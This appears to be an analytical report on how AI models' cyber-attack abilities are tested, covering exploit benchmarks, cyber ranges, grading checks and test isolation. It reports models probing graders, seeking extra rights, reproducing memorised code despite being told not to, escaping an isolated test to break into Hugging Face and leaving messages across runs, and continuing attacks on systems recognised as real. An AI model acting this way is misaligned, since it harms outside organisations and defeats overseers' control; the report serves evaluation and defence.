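Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic tested it on *ExploitBench*. GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six, so the two models are about equal on this test. The totals don't show how many different flaws each model exploited, or whether both models exploited the same ones.

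The 12% and 14% success rates are not comparable with the results from May. In the original test, Mythos Preview succeeded in a median of two out of three runs on the 18 flaws it exploited, which implies a success rate of at least 23% across all its runs. The setup must have differed, perhaps in the harness or the budget.

Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai's own *ExploitBench* scores were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. The 54.4% is hard to reconcile with 50 successes in 410 attempts if both measure full exploits. Z.ai may have reported the average share of the 16 abilities, which would be much higher. In Z.ai's comparison, two models beat GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

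Other tests also put GLM-5.3 slightly behind the best closed models. Kumari reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated the gap at about four months across its cyber benchmarks. On an internal Anthropic benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) found that for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 could turn fixes into working one-click exploits before the fixes had shipped. Attackers can therefore now download a model with roughly the ability that only Mythos Preview showed in May.

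The kernel results from May are probably out of date too. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model built exploits for 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel with a normal system's defences on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 11 kernel successes between them with defences on. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's system found the flaws itself and attacked the most promising of the 1,724 it could reproduce, while *ExploitGym* assigned the flaws. The flaws were also new, so the result does not measure success on N-days. But a model that can exploit so many flaws without a published fix would presumably also do well when a fix is available.

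### What the tests show about chaining

All three tests assign one flaw at a time, so they measure whether a model can chain primitives within a program. Opus 4.8's Windows runs are the clearest evidence that chaining primitives is a separate difficulty from obtaining them, since the model had several but could not combine them. *ExploitBench* can miss this failure below its top tier because it adds up abilities over a whole run. A model that reads memory with one file and writes to it with another gets credit for both. To reach the top tier, the model has to run code, which requires combining what it needs in a single file.

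None of the three gives a success rate for a chain of separate flaws like Leaf's. Multiplying the rates for the individual links would probably overestimate the chance of success for a given pair of flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 Firefox flaws and 8 of 21 Windows flaws, which would give 17% for a chain of one of each. But the Windows exploits started from an ordinary account, while code inside a browser's sandbox has fewer rights and may be unable to reach the Windows flaw at all.

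However, an attacker can often choose among several flaws, which raises the chance of success. Suppose a machine has five usable flaws for each of the two links in a chain, and the model has a 40% chance of exploiting each flaw. If the chances are independent, it will exploit at least one flaw for a given link 92% of the time, and for both links 85% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because flaws in the same program tend to be hard to exploit for the same reasons, and because the two exploits still have to work together.

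The direct evidence on whether models can chain known flaws comes from single cases. In an Anthropic test that Kumari describes, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller, open-weight version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model chained them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of expert help.

*php2shell*, from the security company Hacktron, describes a harder case. Five models received a working exploit for a pair of known flaws and had to adapt it to one application. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to run code on its local copy but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models failed at the first step. A test on one target is weak evidence of how the models rank in general, but it shows that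 adapting a public exploit can take a capable model hours and that an exploit that works on a practice copy may still fail on the real target.

To get a success rate for Leaf's chain, an evaluator would have to give the model both flaws together many times, preferably with several different pairs of flaws. The evaluator should also test each flaw alone. If the model can exploit each one separately but fails on the chain, the difficulty is in joining them.

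## Testing attacks across a network

An attacker who has run a program on one laptop, as at the end of Leaf's chain, still has to take over other machines to reach a company's file server or its backups. Evaluators test this step on a cyber range, an isolated network of machines built for practising or testing attacks.

### How a cyber range is built and scored

The builder sets up the machines, divides them into groups called subnets, and decides which subnets can communicate. Most builders then plant unpatched flaws, stored passwords and insecure settings that form a route from the starting point to the goal. The model works from its own machine, which has standard security tools.

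The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four subnets and a planted route of 32 steps. The model has to exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out what a compiled program does. The last step is to take data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

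The strictest way to score a range is to count only the runs that reach the goal. Evaluators also give partial credit for how far each run got, but they measure progress in different units. AISI usually reports the number of steps completed, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and counts those. Completing half the attack can therefore mean different things in two reports on the same range.

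### From single steps to a chain

Suppose a model succeeds at each step of an attack 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, the model completes three steps in a row 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and six steps 12% of the time. A model therefore needs a near-perfect success rate at each step to complete long attacks reliably. It would complete a 32-step attack about 3% of the time at 90% per step, and about 52% of the time at 98% per step.

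The steps are often not independent, and the error can go either way. Multiplying the average success rates gives too low a figure when the same cause affects every step. For example, if a model succeeds at 95% of the steps on half the networks in a test and at 45% on the other half, its average is 70%. Multiplying that average predicts that it will complete three steps in 34% of runs and six steps in 12%. It would actually complete them in 47% and 37%, because nearly all its successful runs would be on the networks where it does well. A model that refuses some tasks at the outset produces the same pattern, since a refusal fails every step of that run.

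Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps overestimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds when one step makes the next harder. The model may use up its budget early, crash a machine it needs later, or lose track of a password it found hours before. The exploits may also be incompatible. One may only let the attacker read files when the next requires running commands on the machine, or a network rule may block a connection the next exploit needs.

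*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this last problem is. Its system automatically assembles ranges from known vulnerabilities that an AI agent has already exploited individually. When the researchers combined these vulnerabilities at random, the machines started up correctly in 88.5% of the networks, but an agent given a working procedure for every flaw could complete the attack in only 4%. Choosing vulnerabilities so that each exploit yielded what the next one required raised this to 43.5%, and also checking the network rules raised it to 60%. A list of flaws that a model can exploit one at a time is therefore weak evidence of how many an attacker could chain together in a given network.

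### The same chain at three lengths

Comparing scores on short and long attacks can be misleading if the long attacks involve harder flaws. PACEbench, for instance, has separate groups of isolated targets, blended targets (vulnerable machines mixed with secure ones) and chained targets. If these groups contain different flaws, a lower score on the chained targets isn't necessarily due to chaining.

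Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking all their measurements from the same run. Their benchmark, RangeBench, contains 287 chains of three known vulnerabilities, each on a different machine, deeper in the network than the last. A secret on each machine shows whether the model got in. Reaching the first machine counts as one-hop success, reaching the first two in order as two-hop success, and reaching all three as completing the attack, so all three results involve the same entry flaw. Each chain comes in four network sizes, from about seven visible machines to about 50, which makes 1,148 ranges in all.

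The researchers tested three models from Chinese developers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They ran each model once per range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, the models knew which flaw was on which machine but had no exploit code. Kimi-K3, the best of the four, reached the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. The table compares the results with simple multiplication. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

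| Model | First machine | All three | First rate cubed | Average rate for each later machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% | 73% |

All four models completed far more chains than they would have if every machine had been as hard as the first and the outcomes had been independent. GPT-5.6-Luna completed nearly three times as many.

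Jiang and colleagues stress that between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got into the first machine failed later, which they call a "sustained-compromise gap". But each later machine stopped a smaller share of the runs that reached it than the first machine did, so the gap doesn't show that models get worse as an attack goes on. This doesn't prove that the later machines were easier either, because the first machine had already filtered out the runs where the model refused or gave up early, and probably many of the ranges that suited the model least. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to start the model at the second machine in every range, including those where it had failed at the first.

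Network size had only a modest effect on the completion rate, which fell by about ten percentage points for every model between the smallest and largest networks (from 60.8% to 50.2% for Kimi-K3). The median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. The time limit may have caused part of the fall in completion rates. The limit was supposedly an hour, and the median run in the largest networks took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so many of these runs must have run out of time.

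Prior information made the biggest difference. Kimi-K3 made about 4,400 runs for a collection of attack records, some of them with less information than in the main test:

| What Kimi-K3 knew | Reached the first machine | Completed the chain | Completed it after reaching the first machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry address and the goal | 46% | 15% | 33% |
| The same, and a map of the network | 53% | 20% | 38% |
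| The same, and the services, flaws and passwords needed | 74% | 56% | 76% |

The map helped only a little. The list of flaws and passwords helped with breaking into the first machine and helped even more after that, doubling the completion rate among runs that had got in. An attacker who breaks into an unfamiliar company has no such list, so the 15% and 20% figures are the better guide to that case. The 56% figure fits an insider or an attacker who has already scanned the network. Jiang and colleagues point out that it may also reflect memorized details of the flaws, many of which must appear in the model's training data because they were disclosed between 2010 and 2026.

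RangeBench comes closest to testing whether models can chain N-days, because every link in its chains is a published vulnerability. But its success rates apply only to chains that are known to work. The researchers kept a range only if an agent with working exploits could complete it, and they discarded 38% of the candidates. A model attacking a random network with three unpatched flaws would often find that no chain existed.

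### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has fewer ranges, and they are longer. Folkerts and colleagues introduced two of them, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Cooling Tower has seven steps and involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Models get up to 100 million tokens per run and a simple harness that condenses earlier work when the record grows too long.

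In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so neither average shows the most these models can do.

Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower at that point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in three of ten runs, the first completions by any model, and finished The Last Ones in six of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten runs each, chance could easily explain the difference between the two models on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower completions are better evidence that Mythos Preview had improved.

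These results also show that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. The later version of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, than on Cooling Tower, which has seven. If the steps within each range were equally hard and independent, its results would imply a success rate per step of 98% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. Each range's builder decides what counts as a step, so evaluators should not compare step counts between ranges.

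The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes an AISI chart in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were getting nearly to the end of The Last Ones by July. The range now does little to separate the best models, though it still separates the open-weight ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks, at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending level with the older Opus 4.5. The short tasks alone would not have shown this difference. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has so few ranges, but Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also describes models that do well on single tasks and fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from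 their own mistakes.

### What partial credit can hide

The average number of steps completed is most useful when no model can finish. Before April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, and only the step counts showed that Opus 4.6 had got further than its predecessors. The average also uses more of the information from each run, which matters when there are only five or ten runs.

The average number of steps becomes misleading once some runs reach the end. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Three of those runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. For an attacker, the difference between the two models lay almost entirely in the three complete runs, but the averages make it look as if Mythos Preview consistently got much further.

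Very different attackers can also have the same average. A model that always stops at step 16 of 32 averages about as many steps as one that finishes half of its runs and fails the rest at the first step. The first model never reaches the goal, but the second almost certainly will at least once in ten attempts.

A step that blocks the rest causes a different error, because the later steps go untested. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial equipment. AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it never reached them. A blocking step can also hide improvement. If a new model is much better at steps 12 to 20 but still can't do step 11, its score won't change. A small gain at step 11 may then add ten steps at once, which looks like a sudden leap in ability.

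The steps that stop a model seem to come fairly late in The Last Ones. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completed 30% of its runs would average about 12 steps in the runs it failed. Mythos Preview averaged about 18 in its seven failed runs, but seven runs are too few to be sure.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by publishing how many runs reached each step and how many got past it. These counts show when one step stops nine runs out of ten, which an average can hide. The evaluator can also start some runs just after that step, with the access it would have provided, to test what the model can do in the rest of the attack. These runs also represent attackers who buy their access.

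Finding out why a run stalled is harder. AISI notes that its curves don't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or cannot keep a long plan going. Testers can check by giving the model the blocked step by itself, with a fresh history and full budget. If it then succeeds, the problem was probably the length of the attack.

Jiang and colleagues tried something similar while building their ranges. In 77 cases, an agent with working exploits failed to complete an attack, and a second agent judged that the cause was how the first had carried out the attack, not a fault in the range. With another 100 turns and no help, the first agent succeeded in 14 of the 77. When the second agent told it which step had failed, it succeeded in 31. So in many of these cases the first agent had been able to carry out the attack but had not noticed where it was going wrong. However, more than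 half still failed with the hint, and a hint's success doesn't show that the original problem was planning. An attacker who watched the run might be able to give the same hint.

### A range without a planted route

A planted route guarantees that the attack is possible and that the builder has thought of every step. Real networks don't come with that guarantee, and AISI left the route out of a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

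Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate office, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automatic security software on its machines. The model starts without a password and has to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the services they found, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

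In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs could still have a true success rate of about 78%. But if the task consisted of ten equally hard, independent steps, the model would have to succeed at each step more than 97% of the time to reach even that rate.

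GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly finished The Last Ones, and it scored 94% on single network-attack tasks, against 100% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither result would have led an evaluator to expect such a large difference on Zero Energy. The single tasks were probably too easy to show it, and The Last Ones did not require the models to find their own route.

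A misconfigured router made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, so in effect they started inside the network. The result is therefore little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

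The result also doesn't measure how well models chain N-days. The models had to find weaknesses themselves, and none of the reports gives the share that were already public. The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, but the models had no internet access to look up recent flaws. To measure N-day chaining, an evaluator would need a record of the flaws used, which the specification for Leaf requires.

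### What the ranges leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is people defending the network. AISI writes that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts. A model can therefore scan every machine and try every password without needing to avoid detection. Zero Energy's security software could block some actions automatically, but nobody monitored its warnings. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

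Irregular's tests give some reason to think that defenders would make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at exploitation and network attack, but about the same at avoiding detection, where it succeeded at only 52% of single tasks, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on what it calls fully hardened targets. That need not contradict Zero Energy, since the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

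Long attacks give defenders more time to react. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker in any given hour. An attack that lasts 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, would then finish without being stopped about 45% of the time, and one that lasts 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. The 5% is invented, and a model might work more quietly and slowly if it had evidence of monitoring. But the example shows how two models could get the same perfect score on a range without defenders even if one would be much more dangerous in practice. Defenders also raise the attacker's cost per success.

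RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should now include active defenders, because models may soon saturate ranges of passive, vulnerable machines. But tests with human defenders are expensive and hard to repeat, because teams react differently. A cheaper first step is to run ordinary monitoring software on the range without letting it interfere, record when each run triggers its first serious alert, and report how many runs reached the goal before triggering one.

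Other omissions could make the attack easier or harder. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Cloud services might have stopped the models or given them another way in. Real users and old machines usually help an attacker, and Haigh told Infosecurity Magazine that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

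AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own computing platform. One of them, using less than £150 in tokens, found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but doubted that a routine review would have found it. The cause was a misconfiguration, not an N-day, and the attacker would already need an account. But nobody had planted the chain or chosen the system for having a known attack, so this is some evidence that models can chain steps in networks not built to test them.

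## Checking successes and isolating the test

A model may wrongly report that its exploit works, or it may submit the right secret without having attacked anything. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that the attack reached the specified end state, that it used the assigned flaws, and that the model did not already have the answer. No single check provides evidence of all three, so evaluators combine several.

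### What each check catches

| Check | False success it catches | False success it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A random secret that only a successful attack should reveal | The model claims success, guesses the answer or remembers it | The model can read the secret without an attack, or reaches it through another flaw |
| Running the attack on the vulnerable and the fixed version | The attack works through a flaw that the fix did not touch | The attack fails on the fixed version for a reason unrelated to the fix |
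| Replaying the attack on a fresh machine | The attack depends on something the model changed while practising | The attack uses another flaw that the fresh machine also has |
| Varying the memory layout | The attack relies on addresses copied from one run | The model remembers a complete exploit that works out the addresses each time |
| Reviewing the transcript | The model looked up the answer, used another flaw or interfered with the grader | The reviewer misjudges the run, or the transcript doesn't show where an idea came from |

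In *ExploitGym*, each target generates its own random secret, or flag. To check that an exploit can read memory, the grader in *ExploitBench* writes a random number somewhere in memory and requires the exploit to return it. Both methods fail if there is an easier way to get the secret. V8's test program had functions that could read files directly, so *ExploitGym*'s developers had to remove them. They also left out programs that run scripts by design, because a model could have read the flag with a line of ordinary script.

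Models alter the machines they practise on, so their exploits should be checked on a fresh one. *ExploitBench* lets the model edit and rebuild V8 freely, but the grader runs the submitted file on untouched copies, in a new directory each time.

*ExploitBench* gives credit only if an exploit works with all three memory layouts that the grader tries. An audit of 615 runs found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none of those submissions earned credit. The rule also rejects some exploits that an attacker could use. An exploit that works 80% of the time passes all three checks only 51% of the time, though a model that submits it twice has a 76% chance of passing at least once.

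Running a model's attack on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of a program is the easiest way to check that a success came from the assigned flaw. This works well for crashes but less well for complete exploits, because rebuilding a program can move its contents in memory. An exploit may then fail on the fixed version even though it never used the assigned flaw. *ExploitBench* makes this comparison when it checks whether a file triggers the flaw, but it seems to grade the higher tiers on the vulnerable version alone. If so, a model that ran code by exploiting a different V8 flaw would still get credit.

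For a chain, the evaluator needs a separate comparison for each link. Leaf's exploit should fail on a machine where only the document viewer's flaw is fixed, and on one where only the operating system's flaw is fixed. If it works on either machine, the model has found an attack that doesn't need one of the two assigned flaws.

A program can search transcripts for known kinds of cheating. Cheng and colleagues describe this search as a backstop to *ExploitBench*'s other checks. Besides the fixed addresses, it found 19 cases in which a model probed the grader or tried to gain extra rights, and two in which a model tried to write outside its permitted folder. None of these cases earned credit. But a program cannot easily judge which flaw an exploit used, so a person or a second model usually makes that judgment.

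### Exploits through another flaw

*ExploitGym* uses a second model to judge whether the exploit used the assigned flaw, based on the full transcript, the exploit and a description of the flaw. This check changes the results a great deal.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
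| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Across all seven models, the check removed 206 of 575 successes (36%). The share will differ in other tests. For instance, OpenAI found that 20 of 200 claimed kernel exploits (10%) relied on another flaw.

The models usually switched flaws because they found a more useful one nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, a model concluded that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and looked for a new one, in a few cases by feeding the program large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

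*ExploitGym* compared two judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Opus 4.6, with human experts on 58 successful runs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts every time. The Opus 4.6 judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used a different flaw from the one being tested. For most models, both judges scored every captured flag. They agreed on 294 of 313, and people settled the rest.

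Only the Opus 4.6 judge checked Mythos Preview's runs, so the count of 157 successes is probably slightly too high. The experts had attributed 28 of the 58 exploits to other flaws, and the judge wrongly accepted two of those 28, or 7%. At that error rate, about five of the 157 used another flaw. With only 28 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be 20%, which would lower the count to about 140, still ahead of GPT-5.5.

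*ExploitBench* objects to model judges in general because they may be biased and may give different verdicts on the same run. Its own grader always gives the same result for the same file and random seed. That consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't help with anything the grader doesn't check. If a program can't establish which flaw an exploit used, two model judges from different developers, with people deciding the disagreements, seem a reasonable substitute.

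Whether an unintended route should count depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. It shouldn't count in a test of how well a model exploits a given flaw. Some programs contain much easier flaws than the assigned one, and the model may remember published flaws in an old version, so counting every flag would measure several skills at once. *ExploitGym* also has a defensive purpose, to find out how serious a particular flaw is, and an exploit for a different flaw doesn't help with that.

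If the test is meant to measure how dangerous the model is, an unintended route should count, though it may overstate the danger. Test programs are often old versions with many flaws besides the assigned one, while a real machine that is a week behind on its updates may have only a few known flaws. To check, the evaluator can repeat the exploit on the newest version of the program. If it still works, the model has found a zero-day, which is worse than what the test was meant to measure. If it fails, the success may apply only to machines that nobody has updated for a long time.

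The cost estimate also depends on which successes count. For the same spending, GPT-5.5's cost per success is 1.75 times as high when only successes using the assigned flaw count as when every flag counts. For Mythos Preview, it is 1.44 times as high.

### Answers the model already had

A model can also capture a flag without exploiting any flaw. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,056 correct flags that six models had obtained on four sets of security puzzles. The models had obtained 72.9% of the flags by carrying out an attack. Human reviewers confirmed that the models had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% were supported by neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning.

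Most of the unsupported flags resulted from flaws in the puzzles. In 151 cases the model could simply read the flag, while only 17 involved recalling the answer or looking it up. In one of the 17, the model could not download the file it was supposed to analyse, but it called the puzzle well known and gave the correct flag. In another, the model could not reach the target and found the organisers' published solution online.

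Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the ranking of the models. That rule is probably too strict, because it also rejects flags that models worked out, which is a legitimate way to solve a code-breaking puzzle. The percentages also don't carry over to N-day tests, which involve real software and often use a new random flag for each run. But the study shows that evaluators have to review individual runs. Removing bad puzzles would not have been enough, because 40.3% of the puzzles that at least one model solved had both supported and unsupported solutions. A keyword search of the command that first revealed the flag didn't separate the two, marking 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious.

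A random flag prevents a model from reciting a memorised answer, but the model may still remember how to exploit the vulnerability. The vulnerabilities in *ExploitBench* are public, and descriptions of how to exploit them exist. *ExploitBench* reports that models recalled general techniques, much as a human expert would, and does not claim to have ruled out memorised exploits. Its claim that the grader gives no credit for memorised exploits is too strong. The varied memory layouts defeat an address copied from a published exploit, but a model that remembered a whole exploit, including the part that finds the addresses, could pass.

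Models can remember ordinary code as well, and a model that remembers a program's original code can presumably notice where an altered version differs. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Not all of those successes depended on memory, because the remembered code gave the model an early clue in some runs but only supported a finding it had already made in others.

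Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using code it remembers, and telling it not to apparently doesn't either. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code.

A model's memory of the code probably matters less in N-day tests that supply the fix, because the fix already shows where the old and new versions differ. Memory of an exploit matters more. A success that relies on it still counts, since an attacker using the model gets its memory too, but it predicts little about a flaw published next month, for which the model cannot have seen an exploit. The evaluator should therefore report results separately for flaws disclosed before and after the end of the model's training data. A lower success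 rate on the newer flaws suggests that memory helped, although the newer flaws may also be harder.

Another remedy is to build a new test and keep it private. To make CyScenarioBench, Irregular studies real incidents and records the attackers' decisions and the conditions each step required. It arranges these into a tree of possible routes and builds a new network around the tree. Some scenarios include simulated employees, whom the model may have to deceive, or recordings of meetings that mention a password. Irregular does not publish the scenarios, so they should not appear in training data, but outsiders cannot check the tasks or the grading. Even if the network is new, models may have been trained on material about the programs it runs.

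GLM-5.3 attempted 13 of these scenarios and completed three of them at least once, which Help Net Security reports as Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It moved from a compromised application to internal services and coordinated actions on several machines. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on single tasks but completed no scenario. A scenario counted as completed if one run succeeded, so three out of 13 isn't a success rate per attempt. Irregular built the scenarios from scratch, so memory is a less likely explanation for these successes than for the flaw-finding results.

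### Keeping the model inside the test

Evaluators usually block internet access, partly so that a model can't look up the answer. In *ExploitGym*, models can install standard software packages and fetch the tools for building V8, but they cannot reach anything else outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had reached real systems during security tests.

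OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its models had attempted *ExploitGym* in a highly isolated environment, where the only permitted connection was to an internal service for installing packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

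The incident also meant that the test runs could not give a meaningful success rate or cost per success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models could work out the correct flags from the benchmark's public code, and that the company's version of the grader did not check which flaw they had used. A model could therefore pass without exploiting anything. Some models had the right flag for days but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the published benchmark also checks which flaw was used. Models also left messages for one another across runs that were supposed to be separate, so the runs were no longer independent attempts.

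Tasks that may have no solution seem to have made the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages. An evaluator can remove tasks with no known solution or let the model declare a task impossible. The second option risks losing successes if the model gives up too early, as Opus 4.7 did in *ExploitGym*.

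OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environments, but the prompt told them they were in a simulation without it. The prompt also did not limit where they could look for the flag, so they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

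The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three cases.

These runs were poor measurements too. In two of the three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to real ones. If it had given up instead, the evaluator might have blamed the model's lack of skill for a failure caused by a broken test. In the two puzzle runs that Milner and colleagues describe, the model also ran into a missing file or an unreachable target before it recalled or looked up the flag. Evaluators should therefore confirm before each run that the model can reach the target and that a known working attack succeeds against it.

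Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day the review began. It acknowledged that nobody had properly checked the internet connections beforehand or watched the runs as they happened, and it promised more continuous monitoring and closer checks on outside suppliers. OpenAI announced more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning. It also gave outside investigators access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at the company.

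Full isolation makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker can search the web. To reduce the difference, an evaluator can put saved copies of the advisories, documentation and source code on the isolated network, leaving out published exploits unless the specification allows them. Before the run starts, the evaluator should test whether the model's machine can reach the internet, including through any service that installs packages. The evaluator should also tell the model exactly which machines it may attack.

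## How much help and computing budget to give the model

A run can fail because the model lacks the skill, or because the evaluator gave it poor tools, let it lose track of earlier work or stopped it too soon. The score is zero in every case, so evaluators can't tell the causes apart from the score alone. Elicitation is the search for a setup in which the model fails only if it lacks the skill. No evaluator can try every setup, so the best result is a lower limit on what the model can do.

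An evaluator who gives a model too few tokens may wrongly conclude that it can't do the work. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study from outside security, a model called Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 construction runs when it could write at most 115,000 tokens, because it used them up before producing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62.

Searching too hard for the best prompts and tools on the test itself overstates the model's ability. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same few flaws and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. It is safer to choose the prompts and tools on one set of flaws and run the test on another.

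### Tools and long histories

In 2025, models seemed to need special tools to attack several machines. *ExploitBench* cites a 2025 paper on Incalmo, a system that uses language models to attack test networks, which found that other open-source systems running on Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not carry out such attacks. This fits Anthropic's report that models needed a suitable toolkit. The best models now seem to depend less on one. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones when AISI ran it with a standard harness, the usual security tools and some extra ones for cyber tasks. A weaker model may still need a toolkit, so an evaluator should try one before concluding that a cheap open-weight model can't attack a network.

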